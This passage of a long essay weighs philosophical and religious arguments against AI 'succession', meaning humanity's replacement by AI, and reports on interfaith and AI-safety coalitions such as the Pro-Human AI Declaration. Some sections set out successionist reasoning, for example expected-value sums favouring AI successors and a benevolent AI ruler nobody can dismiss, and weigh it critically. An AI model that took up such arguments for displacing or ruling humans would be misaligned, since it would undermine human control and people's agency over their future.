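4. A reason like this needs no backing from outside human life.
5. Therefore we may favour human beings because they are human.

A racist might say the same about his own race. Williams replied that racists, when challenged, have hardly ever given "he's black" as their only reason. They also made false claims about intelligence and character, and people who favour humans don't usually rely on further claims of that kind. This reply seems inadequate, since a racist who gave up the false claims and simply preferred his own people would still be wrong. Williams also pointed out that animals can't argue with us, so the only question is how we should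 treat them, whereas a man who thought the only question about women was how men should treat them would already be prejudiced. This second reply doesn't apply to an AI, which can argue with us.

Williams anticipated something like this when he imagined benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, which is very close to control succession. He expected humans to divide into "collaborators" and "resisters", with the resisters appealing to loyalty to their species. The aliens might even conclude that things will never improve here until we are gone, and people who think moral principles must be acceptable to any rational being might have to agree with the aliens. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

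Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, vary the burning building case by supposing that the humans inside are permanently unconscious. They think we would then feel much less need to send everyone to the rescue, which suggests that we care more about persons, beings with a certain kind of mental life, than about humans as such. If a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a kindly alien in another, they think we must save the alien. They allow that we may prefer the human when both are persons, because humans developed their abilities through a history they share only with each other, but this reason is weak and applies only after we have met our duties to all persons.

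A believer will dislike that test, since the unconscious patient bears God's image as fully as anyone. On this point the believer is closer to Williams than to his critics. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams's position and tries to explain why transhumanists find it so misguided.

Even if loyalty to other humans should only break ties in a rescue, so that we must sometimes save an alien first, it doesn't follow that we must make room for aliens.

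*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, an outline of the essay, raises a more damaging objection, that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view any more than Williams does. Larry Page could say that he, as a human being, cares about minds and doesn't mind what they are made of. Some people in online debates about succession say they feel no closer to humans ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. Williams can ask them which side they are on, but they have an answer, and nothing in his argument shows that it's mistaken.

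### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. If we could build a grander pyramid, but only on the same spot, we might have good reason to keep the old one. A family might similarly keep a shabby dining table because a grandfather built it. Cohen thought both kinds of reason apply to human beings, who are valuable and are also "us".

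Cohen's argument directly answers Derek Shiller, who asked what could make human value irreplaceable and found only naturalness. Cohen holds that humans need no special property, because there is some reason to keep anything valuable, even when something better could replace it. Pugh and his colleagues object that the argument does little against enhancement, which usually improves people rather than replacing them. Shiller can't make that objection, because he proposes replacing them.

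But Cohen admitted that a large enough gain could justify the loss, and Shiller thinks the gain would be very large. Also, if happy AIs already ran the planet, Cohen's bias would be a reason to keep them rather than bring humans back.

### The right to protect a way of life

Some opponents of succession prefer to talk about rights:

1. People may defend their lives, their families and their way of life without proving that these are the best available.
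2. Humanity's survival and its say over the future are part of what they are defending.
3. Therefore they may resist succession even if someone proves that the successors would be better.

In 1965 Liverpool flooded the Welsh-speaking village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir, and forty years later the city council apologised. It would have been odd to ask the villagers to prove that their chapel and school were worth more than a city's water supply.

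A successionist can answer that Liverpool did need water, and that governments sometimes have to move people for a great benefit. But the villagers could go on living somewhere else, which humanity could not do if it were replaced.

The charge that the right is arbitrary is harder to answer. Someone could claim it for her village, for humanity or for all conscious beings, and the argument includes no basis for choosing among them. AIs could claim it too, as could company founders determined to build a successor. If everyone may pursue their own aims without justifying them, the strongest will get their way, and before long the strongest may be AIs.

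The best reply is that a right to keep what you have doesn't include taking what others have. The founders may run their own lives as they please, but they may not risk everyone else's. Humans and AIs could both accept that rule. Unfortunately, it permits a slow handover in which people freely sell, delegate and retire until machines own and run everything. Like the ban on killing, it also doesn't forbid a peaceful extinction.

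### Humanism without a fixed human nature

Sigal Samuel agrees with Williams about the universe, writing in Vox that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". She recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me." The idea on the second slip comes from the Mishnah passage that compares human beings to coins stamped with the seal of Adam.

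Samuel's point that value is always value to someone counts against Daniel Faggella's claim to ask "the cosmic questions". But a successionist can accept the point and add that a conscious AI would be someone. The point gives neither humans nor AIs priority over the other, and since we are already here, that may be enough for us.

Samuel also thinks that humanism has to allow for change. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she interviews Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. Vallor rejects the idea that human beings have a blueprint that technology takes us away from. She thinks people have been changing themselves with language, tools and buildings since they came down from the trees. She calls this "autofabrication", or self-making, a word she borrows from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. As far as we know, she says,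 no other creature has to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently or keep its promises.

This is a good reason to oppose control succession, because people who leave every important choice to a machine have stopped making themselves. It is less useful against experiential succession, because a successionist could call the creation of an heir humanity's last and boldest act of self-making. Vallor might answer that people can't make themselves by ceasing to exist. She told Vox that for a being under threat, "survival is a positive future".

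Her humanism is compatible with people sharing the planet with many new kinds of mind, and she has no principled reason to think machine minds are impossible. But she objects to companies selling today's chatbots as if they were already minds.

### Loyalty as a sum

The most mathematical secular case against replacement comes from Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks a community should judge the future by its own connection with whoever lives in it. It should multiply each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness, *c*, and add up the results:

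*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Connectedness is the share of the community's pattern (its history, memories, projects and relationships) that a being carries. If several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it.

Suppose 100 people live in a town, each with a well-being of 50. Together they carry all of the town's pattern, so their connectedness adds up to 1 and the total is 1 × 50 = 50. Then AIs, each with a well-being of 100, replace them. The AIs speak the town's language and know some of its history, but together they carry only a tenth of the pattern, so their total is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The total is the same for a hundred AIs or a hundred trillion, because extra copies only divide the same tenth into smaller shares.

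So a successionist who accepts this equation can't win the argument by promising more AIs. He could still win it by promising AIs that carry more than half of the pattern, and a system that had read every diary and letter in the town might do so. Hendrycks wouldn't necessarily object, because he wants to restrict the autonomy of AIs only until society has assimilated them and doesn't want permanent human rule over them.

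Believers have a different reason to be wary of the equation. It gives the most weight to those who have something nobody else has, so a newborn, with no memories or projects, seems to count for very little. The belief that dignity is a gift is supposed to rule out rankings like this.

### Caution

Someone who feels no loyalty to humanity at all could still accept an argument from caution:

1. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI is conscious.
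2. If AIs are not conscious, a world containing only AIs would have nobody in it to enjoy anything.
3. Human extinction is irreversible, whereas people can end a delay whenever they like.
4. Therefore nobody should replace humanity until we know more.

Uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious isn't enough by itself to reject succession. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious AIs is worth 100, a future of unconscious AIs is worth 0, and the chance that the AIs are conscious is 5%. Replacing humanity now would then have an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5, five times the value of keeping human beings for good.

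But a third option is to find out first whether the AIs are conscious, and replace humanity only if they are. Its expected value is (0.05 × 100) + (0.95 × 1) = 5.95, minus the value lost by waiting. That loss would be small for a successionist who expects AIs to flourish for billions of years, even if finding out took a century. So even someone who values AI lives a hundred times more than ours has reason to wait.

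A successionist may reply that we might never find out, and that waiting would then amount to a permanent ban. He may also worry that conscious AIs are suffering under human control in the meantime. That would be a reason to treat them better, which people can do without letting them replace humanity. The main weakness of the argument is that a convincing theory of consciousness could remove the doubt it depends on. People who had no other reason to oppose succession would then have to change their minds.

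### Agreement without shared reasons

Some of these arguments contradict the religious ones. Williams acknowledged that if God is specially concerned with humanity, nothing could be more absolute than that, but he thought belief in humanity's absolute importance was dead or dying. Vallor agreed with Samuel that transhumanism resembles Christendom because both tell people to put up with the present and wait for a perfect world, a comparison that Christian opponents of succession might dislike.

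John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for people in this position. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens would never agree about God or the good life. He thought they could still agree on principles of justice without finding each other's reasons convincing. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith is worthless unless it is free, while a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people live better when they choose for themselves.

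Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who would have stopped tolerating each other as soon as either became dominant. People in an overlapping consensus support the principle because they think it right, and would keep to it if they became stronger.

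"Nobody may replace humanity with AI" could be a principle of this kind. A rabbi can support it because every person bears God's image, and an atheist can support it out of loyalty to other people. They can put it in a joint statement that doesn't mention God. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told of people with violently opposed ideologies who drew up a list of human rights in the 1940s. They said they agreed about the rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

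A coalition against succession does sometimes need to ask why its members oppose it. Rawls worried about changes in power, but the coalition also has to worry about changes in the facts. An AI researcher may oppose succession only because nobody knows how to build a reliably kind superintelligence. He is a useful ally today, but he would have no reason to stay in the coalition if his company learned how to build one.

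### Where the verdicts differ

Everyone discussed so far who opposes succession would object to a company that planned to replace humanity next year. They would give different answers about more distant cases:

| Case | Image of God | Loyalty to humanity | Revised humanism | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary enhancement | Healing is good; going further is disputed | Mostly allowed | Allowed, if people freely choose it | Allowed, if people can undo it |
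| Gradual change into non-human descendants | Disputed | Unclear where loyalty ends | Possibly acceptable | Go slowly |
| AI shown to be conscious | Still no replacement | Still no replacement | Share the planet | Main objection gone |
| Successor proved morally better | Still no replacement | Still no replacement | Ask "better for whom?" | Little objection left |

Gradual change is awkward for believers. If every generation edited its children's genes a little, the people of the year 10,000 might be as unlike us as we are unlike chimpanzees. In Genesis 5 the image passes from parent to child, and each of these people would have parents. A believer who relies on descent to exclude machines from the image would therefore seem to have to include these descendants, however strange. Williams's loyalty is to a species, so it presumably would stop covering them at some point, but nobody could say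 in which generation.

The morally better successor is less of a problem for Christians than it might seem, because they already believe that angels are better than humans and don't conclude that angels should be given the earth. But Christians also believe that some moral principles hold for all rational beings, and Williams thought this belief could lead people to side with the aliens. Christians can resist the aliens' plan to remove us because the universal law they believe in forbids killing human beings. It's less clear that this law forbids accepting the aliens' gentle government, unless Christians add the premise that people may not give away the authority God gave them.

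### Samuel's objection to the encyclical

Samuel thinks the usual "pro-human" reply to successionists can't guide humanity over the long run, because human beings have never stopped changing. People who give this reply name certain fixed traits that make humans unique, value only humans as they currently exist, and accept technology that cures disease but not technology that augments people. She gives *Magnifica Humanitas* as an example, quoting Pope Leo's call "to remain profoundly human".

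She quotes only the first part of Leo's sentence. LaPresse (2026) prints the rest, in which he describes this humanity as given to us and "revealed in its fullness in Christ". So his standard is the humanity revealed in Christ, not *Homo sapiens* as it was in 2026. In his view, a woman who lived in a cave 30,000 years ago and a woman with a computer chip in her brain have the same dignity, because God made both of them and calls both to himself. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* also points out that the encyclical doesn't reject technology as such. Leo's list of human achievements did invite Samuel's criticism, but his account of dignity doesn't depend on that list.

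This answers Samuel's charge about fixed traits, but not her question of how to decide what changes to accept. If dignity doesn't depend on traits, no change of traits can take it away. A couple therefore can't use the doctrine to decide whether to edit their daughter's genes to give her a better memory, because she would have the same dignity either way.

Catholics look for guidance in the idea that the body is also a gift. The International Theological Commission calls personal identity "a gift and a task", and writes of shaping it "starting from the body given". Vallor could agree that identity is a task, but not that someone gave it to us. Starting from the body suggests a presumption against remaking it, but that presumption needs exceptions for vaccines and hip replacements, and someone has to decide which other changes should be allowed for the same reasons.

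Vallor doesn't offer a rule either. She recommends care, solidarity, and repair of the systems people depend on. This is sensible advice for the next ten years, but it doesn't settle what should happen in the distant future. She would probably say the omission is deliberate, because she thinks philosophers who dwell on it distract people from present needs.

### Whether a religious ground is firmer

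A religious ground is firmer in at least one way. If God made every person inviolable, that remains true even when people grow tired of each other, when AIs become delightful, or when a clever argument seems to prove that humanity should go. Loyalty to humanity gives a reason only to people who feel it. A widow who has talked to an AI every evening for ten years may feel more loyal to it than to eight billion strangers. Williams could only ask her which side she was on, whereas a priest could tell her that she was mistaken about what human beings are worth.

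But the priest's argument gives her no reason to reject succession if she doesn't believe in God. Secular arguments are easier to share because they depend on fewer beliefs. Nearly everybody cares about some other human beings and can see why we shouldn't rush into something irreversible. A politician trying to persuade both religious and secular voters will get further with those arguments than with Genesis 9.

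Believers also disagree about what their religious reasons require, and those who follow Augustine or Barth can't say that God commands humanity to continue. An atheist who loves humanity and wants it to continue might object to a peaceful extinction more reliably than they would.

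## Joint declarations by religious groups and AI safety organisations

Religious leaders and AI safety researchers began working together before anyone had settled these arguments. Much of their joint work has involved the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has tried since 2014 to prevent powerful technologies from causing large-scale disasters. One of its founders, the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote down Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk.

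### The Future of Life Institute's religious programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains in *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* why it wanted religious partners. FLI estimates that about 84% of people believe in or subscribe to a traditional religion. It complains that people in the AI industry either reject the idea of God or talk about God as something humans could create. It concludes that people with very unrepresentative beliefs are making momentous decisions about the future of life. An atheist can accept this argument, because it is about who gets a say in those decisions and doesn't depend on any religion being true.

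FLI started in 2024 by publishing essays in which Hindu, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim writers described different hopes for AI. The Hindu contributor wanted AI to advance "spiritual evolution", while the Muslim contributor wanted people and communities to remain free to refuse to build AI into their devices and institutions. At a meeting FLI helped to run in Abuja in November 2024, Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that they should lead decisions about what their country does with AI. At another in Nairobi the following July, 25 African bishops and archbishops spent two days discussing what a race to build human-level AI might do to African societies.

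Tegmark made a more pointed request at the Vatican in October 2024, asking the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between AI tools that help people and what FLI calls the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god". The phrase closely resembles the biblical objection to idols. Believers and secular campaigners can both use it, but a Catholic who warns against making a god believes there is a real one, while many people in AI safety use the phrase only as a vivid description of a machine nobody can control.

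### The Vatican workshop and the call for a prohibition

On 12 September 2025, Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, convened and led a working group at the Vatican during a week of events on human fraternity. The group included Tegmark and three of the best-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It addressed a "Global appeal" to Pope Leo XIV, asking for moral red lines around AI development, including a ban on developing superintelligence.

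Eight months later, Leo wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI must be disarmed and that humanity must not be replaced. The appeal may have influenced him, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because the Vatican had already published a long note on AI that January and Leo had his own reasons for taking up the subject.

In October 2025 FLI published a much shorter text for anyone to sign. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it "safely and controllably", and strong public support for doing so. Benanti signed it, along with two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bengio, Hinton, Richard Branson and Prince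 Harry also signed. Kim signed the Rome Joint Statement the same month. Its conditions are nearly the same, but it starts from the image of God, which the FLI text doesn't mention.

The signatories understood the prohibition in different ways. Russell saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, like those other dangerous industries have to meet, and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and completely unnecessary. If engineers proved that they could control a superintelligence, and voters in most countries approved of building one, Russell's stated objection would no longer apply, but Moore might still think it immoral.

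Religious groups and AI safety organisations could sign the same statement because nobody has met its conditions yet. For the same reason, signing it doesn't show that someone opposes AI succession. Someone who hopes to eventually hand the world over to a wise AI could also sign, because they too want engineers to build it carefully, and people could still choose to hand over power afterwards.

### The meeting in New Orleans

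FLI gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to agree on a fuller statement of principles. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes guests who didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Those attending included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, people who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump. After a trial meeting in Manhattan, Tegmark had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen.

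No one from the AI industry was there, because FLI had deliberately left the companies out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate views tend to take over any meeting that includes companies, because they are so large and rich. By contrast, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed the 23 principles for AI research produced at FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California.

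Richardson, who works for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes the discussions in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, another founder of FLI, opened the meeting by arguing that AI companies had stopped trying to help people do things and were now in a "race to replace" them. In a session on dignity that came close to theology, participants said that being a person depends on vulnerability, mutual need and loving relationships as well as reason. They also said that human dignity is inherent but that a person's social dignity can wear away. Catholics make the same distinction between ontological dignity, which nobody can lose, and the respect a person actually receives.

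At least 94% of participants approved each position in the final text. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, was surprised at how quickly they agreed, and compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their party. But FLI had chosen the guests and left out the people most likely to object, and a smaller group had already worked on the text in earlier workshops. The result therefore shows that union organisers and pastors who are worried about AI can agree about it, but not how common that worry is in either group.

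### What the signatories agreed to

FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 33 principles under five headings, on 4 March 2026. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Kim, Moore, Bengio, Russell, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, among the supporters. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, also signed. More than 40 organisations backed the declaration on the day of its release, according to the NBC News report *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. By early December, the declaration's website listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals as signatories (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

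*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) addresses AI successionism most directly in its preamble, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." FLI adds that a broad coalition rejects this path. However, FLI alone signs the preamble. The other signatories say only that they agree with "the spirit" of the 33 principles that follow, none of which explicitly forbids replacing humanity. Kim and Rice have therefore signed a set of rules about AI but not FLI's condemnation of successionists, though they presumably agree with it.

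The word "altering" also widens the fringe to include people who want to merge with machines, a group that Torres complained the label "AI successionist" leaves out. FLI's text links to a post on Sam Altman's blog about merging. But many Christian transhumanists also want to alter humanity, and they would be surprised to be grouped with people who would welcome extinction. None of the principles deals with human enhancement, so they don't help to separate the two groups.

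The principles cover all three meanings of keeping AI subordinate. FLI sums up the purpose as "artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse". The drafters call human control "non-negotiable" and require an off switch for powerful systems. On status, they reject legal personhood for AI. The table applies their wording to cases discussed earlier.

| Case | Do the principles rule it out? | Relevant wording |
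|---|---|---|
| A benevolent AI ruler that nobody can dismiss | Yes | Humans must be able to override AI and keep their agency over the future |
| Five owners with an obedient AI | Yes | No monopolies; major changes need democratic support |
| People merging with machines | No | Only the preamble touches on it |
| A peaceful extinction among AI companions | Partly | AI should not supplant family and friendship |
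| An AI that deserves to be treated as a person | Nobody should build one | No legal personhood for AI systems |

The declaration accepts the most difficult premise in the religious argument for control, that people may not permanently give their authority away, even to a benevolent ruler. It lets humans decide "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI but forbids anything that would irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its future. A population that voted unanimously for permanent rule by a kind and competent AI would break this rule. The declaration doesn't explain why people shouldn't be allowed to make that choice. A believer can justify the rule by appealing to stewardship, and an atheist might say that one generation has no right to bind all later ones.

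The peaceful extinction is harder to classify. A society in which AI companions had replaced other people seems to violate the principle about family and friendship. But people who kept up their friendships and didn't want babies would have violated none of the 33 principles.

### The clause on personhood

Under the personhood clause, AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood", and nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". The second requirement would be unnecessary if it were obvious that no machine could ever deserve to be treated as a person, so the clause doesn't depend on the premise that no artefact could bear God's image. A Southern Baptist who is certain that machines have no souls can sign it while thinking that the second requirement forbids something impossible. A philosopher who expects conscious machines within ten years can also sign it, because it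 prohibits companies from making them.

Legal personhood is also different from moral standing. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they can suffer, while dogs can suffer but are not legal persons. A signatory could therefore support a law against cruelty to AI systems, like the animal cruelty laws in many countries, without contradicting the clause's wording. The clause is probably meant partly to stop an AI's makers from blaming it for harm it did, which they might try if it were a legal person. Another of the principles forbids them to use AI as a shield against liability.

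If a company ignored the advice and built a machine that did deserve personhood, the first half of the clause would still bar the machine from having it in law. The law would then deny a being the status it deserved because of what its makers had done. That is an uncomfortable position for people who believe that dignity doesn't depend on how a being came to exist.

### A text without God

The Declaration never mentions God, the soul, creation or the image of God. It mentions religion three times, as something AI might damage. FLI lists faith among the human experiences at risk, and the Declaration calls for protecting faith communities and religious practice. Dignity and flourishing each appear once, in the preamble, without an explanation of where dignity comes from or what flourishing is.

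FLI hopes that AI will "enhance human dignity". Christians couldn't agree if "dignity" is used in the strict sense of the worth God gives each person, because that worth can't go up or down. They can easily agree if it means the way people treat each other, as it sometimes did in New Orleans. Such vagueness is very useful in a joint statement, though it would weaken a philosophical argument.

The signatories agreed on rules without giving their reasons, which is roughly what Rawls meant by an overlapping consensus. The exception was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a body connected with the main American trade union federation, which attached its own statement to the Declaration. The statement calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and urges people not to concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable. A Catholic could agree with all of this and still think it leaves out the most important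 thing. The Rome statement similarly gives Kim's reasons.

Because the Declaration leaves out reasons, readers can't tell from the text how firmly a signatory would hold to it. Someone might oppose the replacement of humanity in all circumstances, or only until the technology is safe, or mainly because they dislike the companies. Agreement "in spirit" makes this even harder to judge. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft is one of the signatories listed first on the Declaration's website, yet he has described his company's aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays controllable and serves humanity. The Declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Suleyman could reply that his project keeps to the spirit of this because he won't build anything that people can't control. But any company could say that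 about itself, and the clause requires scientific agreement so that companies don't judge their own work.

### Who started it and who pays

FLI runs the religious programme, invited the guests to New Orleans and organised the drafting. It also planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which began in five American states. A sceptic could conclude that an AI safety group has recruited churches to its own cause.

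This is partly true, but religious groups were concerned about AI before FLI recruited them. Southern Baptists published their principles on AI in 2019, five years before FLI's first essays from religious thinkers. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". Many churches could say the same. FLI contributed organisation, money and contacts with scientists, which the churches mostly lacked. Richardson reports that participants in New Orleans called religious communities essential partners but said many of them felt unprepared to deal with AI.

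Suspicion about funding has already hurt Humans First, a related campaign for stricter control of AI. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the campaign's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and that many conservatives regard as left-wing. Some allies of Trump therefore wondered whether Humans First was really a grassroots group. Its leader, Amy Kremer, answered that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center before she joined.

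If a pastor urges his congregation to support a ban on superintelligence and they later find out that a technology charity suggested it, some will feel used, even if they agree with the ban. Religious groups can best prevent this by writing down their own reasons first, as the leaders in Rome did, and by saying openly who is paying for what.

### Extinction and the protection of children

The partners also disagree about what is most urgent. People who work on AI safety tend to worry about machines that escape control and kill everyone. Religious leaders more often talk about lonely teenagers, lost jobs and families who spend the evening with their screens. Before the encyclical came out, Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* predicted that Leo would concentrate on child safety, work and human relationships, and reported that some activists were petitioning him to take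 the end of civilisation more seriously. Afterwards, the Washington research institute CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* praised Leo for recognising a culture of power that degrades human dignity, rather than "a sentient supercomputer", as the immediate threat.

AI developers don't agree about catastrophe either. In RNS's *Pope Leo, come to Silicon Valley* (2026), the Catholic moral theologian Charles Camosy describes conversations with employees of the leading AI laboratories. Some thought there were about 18 months left to act before AI became unstoppable, some thought there was almost no chance of that, and others were in between.

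The Declaration deals with the disagreement by including everyone's concerns. One group of principles covers superintelligence and off switches. Another would stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachments and require them to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users. Some signatories see the two subjects as one. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused Silicon Valley and the American government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". In his view, people are replaced both when a chatbot takes a mother's place at bedtime and when a machine takes humanity's place.

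The comparison is helpful up to a point. A company that has to test its chatbots before release is less likely to release something dangerous by accident. But laws about children are much easier to pass, because hardly anyone opposes protecting them. A parliament could require age checks and parental permission, announce that it has dealt with AI, and still leave companies free to build a superintelligence. A partner who cares mainly about succession would then have spent a lot of effort on laws that don't prevent it.

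### Left and right

Alan Minsky, the head of Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the Declaration from either side. Humans First soon gave reason to doubt this. When its supporters met in a New York church hall in March 2026, Joe Allen represented the Trump movement, and the organisers included a veteran of the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group announced that it was now an organisation of grassroots conservatives. Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, told the Washington Examiner that working together was "a great idea" in theory but that left and right speak and work in completely different ways.

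The larger coalition won't necessarily break up as well. Members of a campaign have to agree every week on slogans, speakers and which politicians to attack, whereas Bannon and Rice only had to agree once, on a document, and never have to share a platform. But signing a document also achieves less than campaigning. In July, Camosy still thought AI had not become a partisan issue, and noted that both Bernie Sanders and Vice President JD Vance were floating dramatic proposals about it. If it does become partisan, American churches will be under pressure to choose a side, since many of their members already vote as a bloc.

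### Whether developers are opponents

Toscano accuses Silicon Valley as if it were a single opponent, and Aguirre has called the pro-human movement "an immune response" to its race to replace humans. Leaving the companies out of New Orleans is consistent with this view. Javorsky's reason for excluding them was sensible, because the drafters were writing rules for companies, and people don't usually ask a factory to help draft the limits on its own pollution. But not everyone who works at these companies wants to replace humans.

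In an October 2026 article, *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy accepts that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley but argues that many people at the AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's pro-human vision. His earlier column describes some of them. On a Saturday in June, more than 300 people, including employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, came to a Silicon Valley parish to hear two panels on the encyclical. Several religious employees were deeply apprehensive about what was happening inside their companies. Others were not religious but were grateful that the pope was speaking up.

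People who give up a Saturday to discuss an encyclical are hardly typical of their industry, so their attendance shows that such employees exist, but not how common they are. Teslo's informal estimate of support for a handover to AI suggests that many others favour one. The laboratories could easily contain both groups. If so, a coalition that treats all their staff as enemies would lose the people best placed to know what the companies are doing and to object from within.

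Unlike FLI, the Vatican invited a developer to the launch. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined Leo at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he and his team had already held several meetings with religious leaders and philosophers. *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes him as acknowledging at the launch that AI companies have incentives that can "conflict with doing the right thing". He added that Anthropic needs moral voices that those incentives cannot bend.

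Hale (2026), in *NYT*, summarises a *New York Times* report that Olah saw an advance copy of *Magnifica Humanitas* a few days before the launch and proposed withdrawing from the event because of the document's position on machine consciousness. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) also carried the story. Hale writes that Leo did not give way and that Anthropic later lobbied his advisers.

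The dispute that almost kept a developer away was about what machines are, not whether they should replace us. Leo could have left open whether machines have feelings without weakening his claim that humanity must not be replaced, because people can be inviolable either way. Olah could have accepted that claim while remaining unsure whether Claude has feelings. The drafters in New Orleans found words about personhood that suit both views. But a pope explaining what human beings are can't leave as much unsaid as a committee can, and many Catholics would have been dismayed if Leo had.

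Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the show of unity hid a deeper conflict between the Church's humanism, which rests on the dignity of finite people, and Silicon Valley's admiration for people who strive to overcome every limit. This may be a fair description of the two cultures, but Olah did attend, and an engineer who wants to cure ageing and a nun who has accepted that she will die can both refuse to be replaced by a machine.

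### Effects on governments and companies

On 9 March 2026, five days after the Declaration came out, FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. DeSantis also wanted a state AI Bill of Rights that would require a parent's consent for children to have companion chatbot accounts. Spitfire News reports that the state senate passed it but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote, even after Kremer led a group from Humans First to his office.

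The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* points to two bills in Congress. One would give AI developers a duty of care towards minors, and the other would strengthen parents' oversight of chatbots. The article presents the bills as reflecting the same concern as the encyclical, which is a weaker claim than that Leo inspired them. Vance has said that the Church is better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI. Three months after the encyclical's release, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reported that it was still gaining support among policymakers and technology leaders.

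As these reports describe them, the Florida measures and the two bills in Congress are about children and chatbots. They would give the coalition some of what it asked for in the Declaration, but not the prohibition on superintelligence that Benanti, Moore and Kim joined the scientists in calling for in 2025.

The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 are closer to that demand, though it would be a guess to credit the Declaration with this. The two also differ greatly, because Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on the limits, while the Declaration's signatories ask for strong public support and independent oversight with the power to say no.

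Religious people have had more direct access to one AI company, Anthropic, which Palladium reports sought the Church's advice while writing the constitution for its latest models. Those conversations could affect how an AI used by millions of people behaves. FLI, by contrast, excluded companies of this kind from the New Orleans meeting.

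## Whether religious people in fact reject AI replacement

Pastors and priests who sign declarations about AI don't necessarily represent their congregations' views. Faith communities would be distinctive allies against succession only if ordinary religious people opposed it, or demanded human control of AI, more than comparable non-religious people do.

A fair test would compare churchgoers with atheists of the same age, education and politics, because American churchgoers differ from other Americans in more than religion. They are older on average, for example, so they might distrust AI for reasons unrelated to their faith. In a 2023 survey of American adults, the Sentience Institute, which studies moral concern for animals and AI, found that the most consistent predictors of attitudes to AI included being religious, age, gender, politics and exposure to stories about AI.

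No survey seems to have asked believers directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Pollsters have asked whether AI is a threat, whether it improves people's lives and how strictly governments should regulate it. The answers are only indirect evidence of what believers think about succession.

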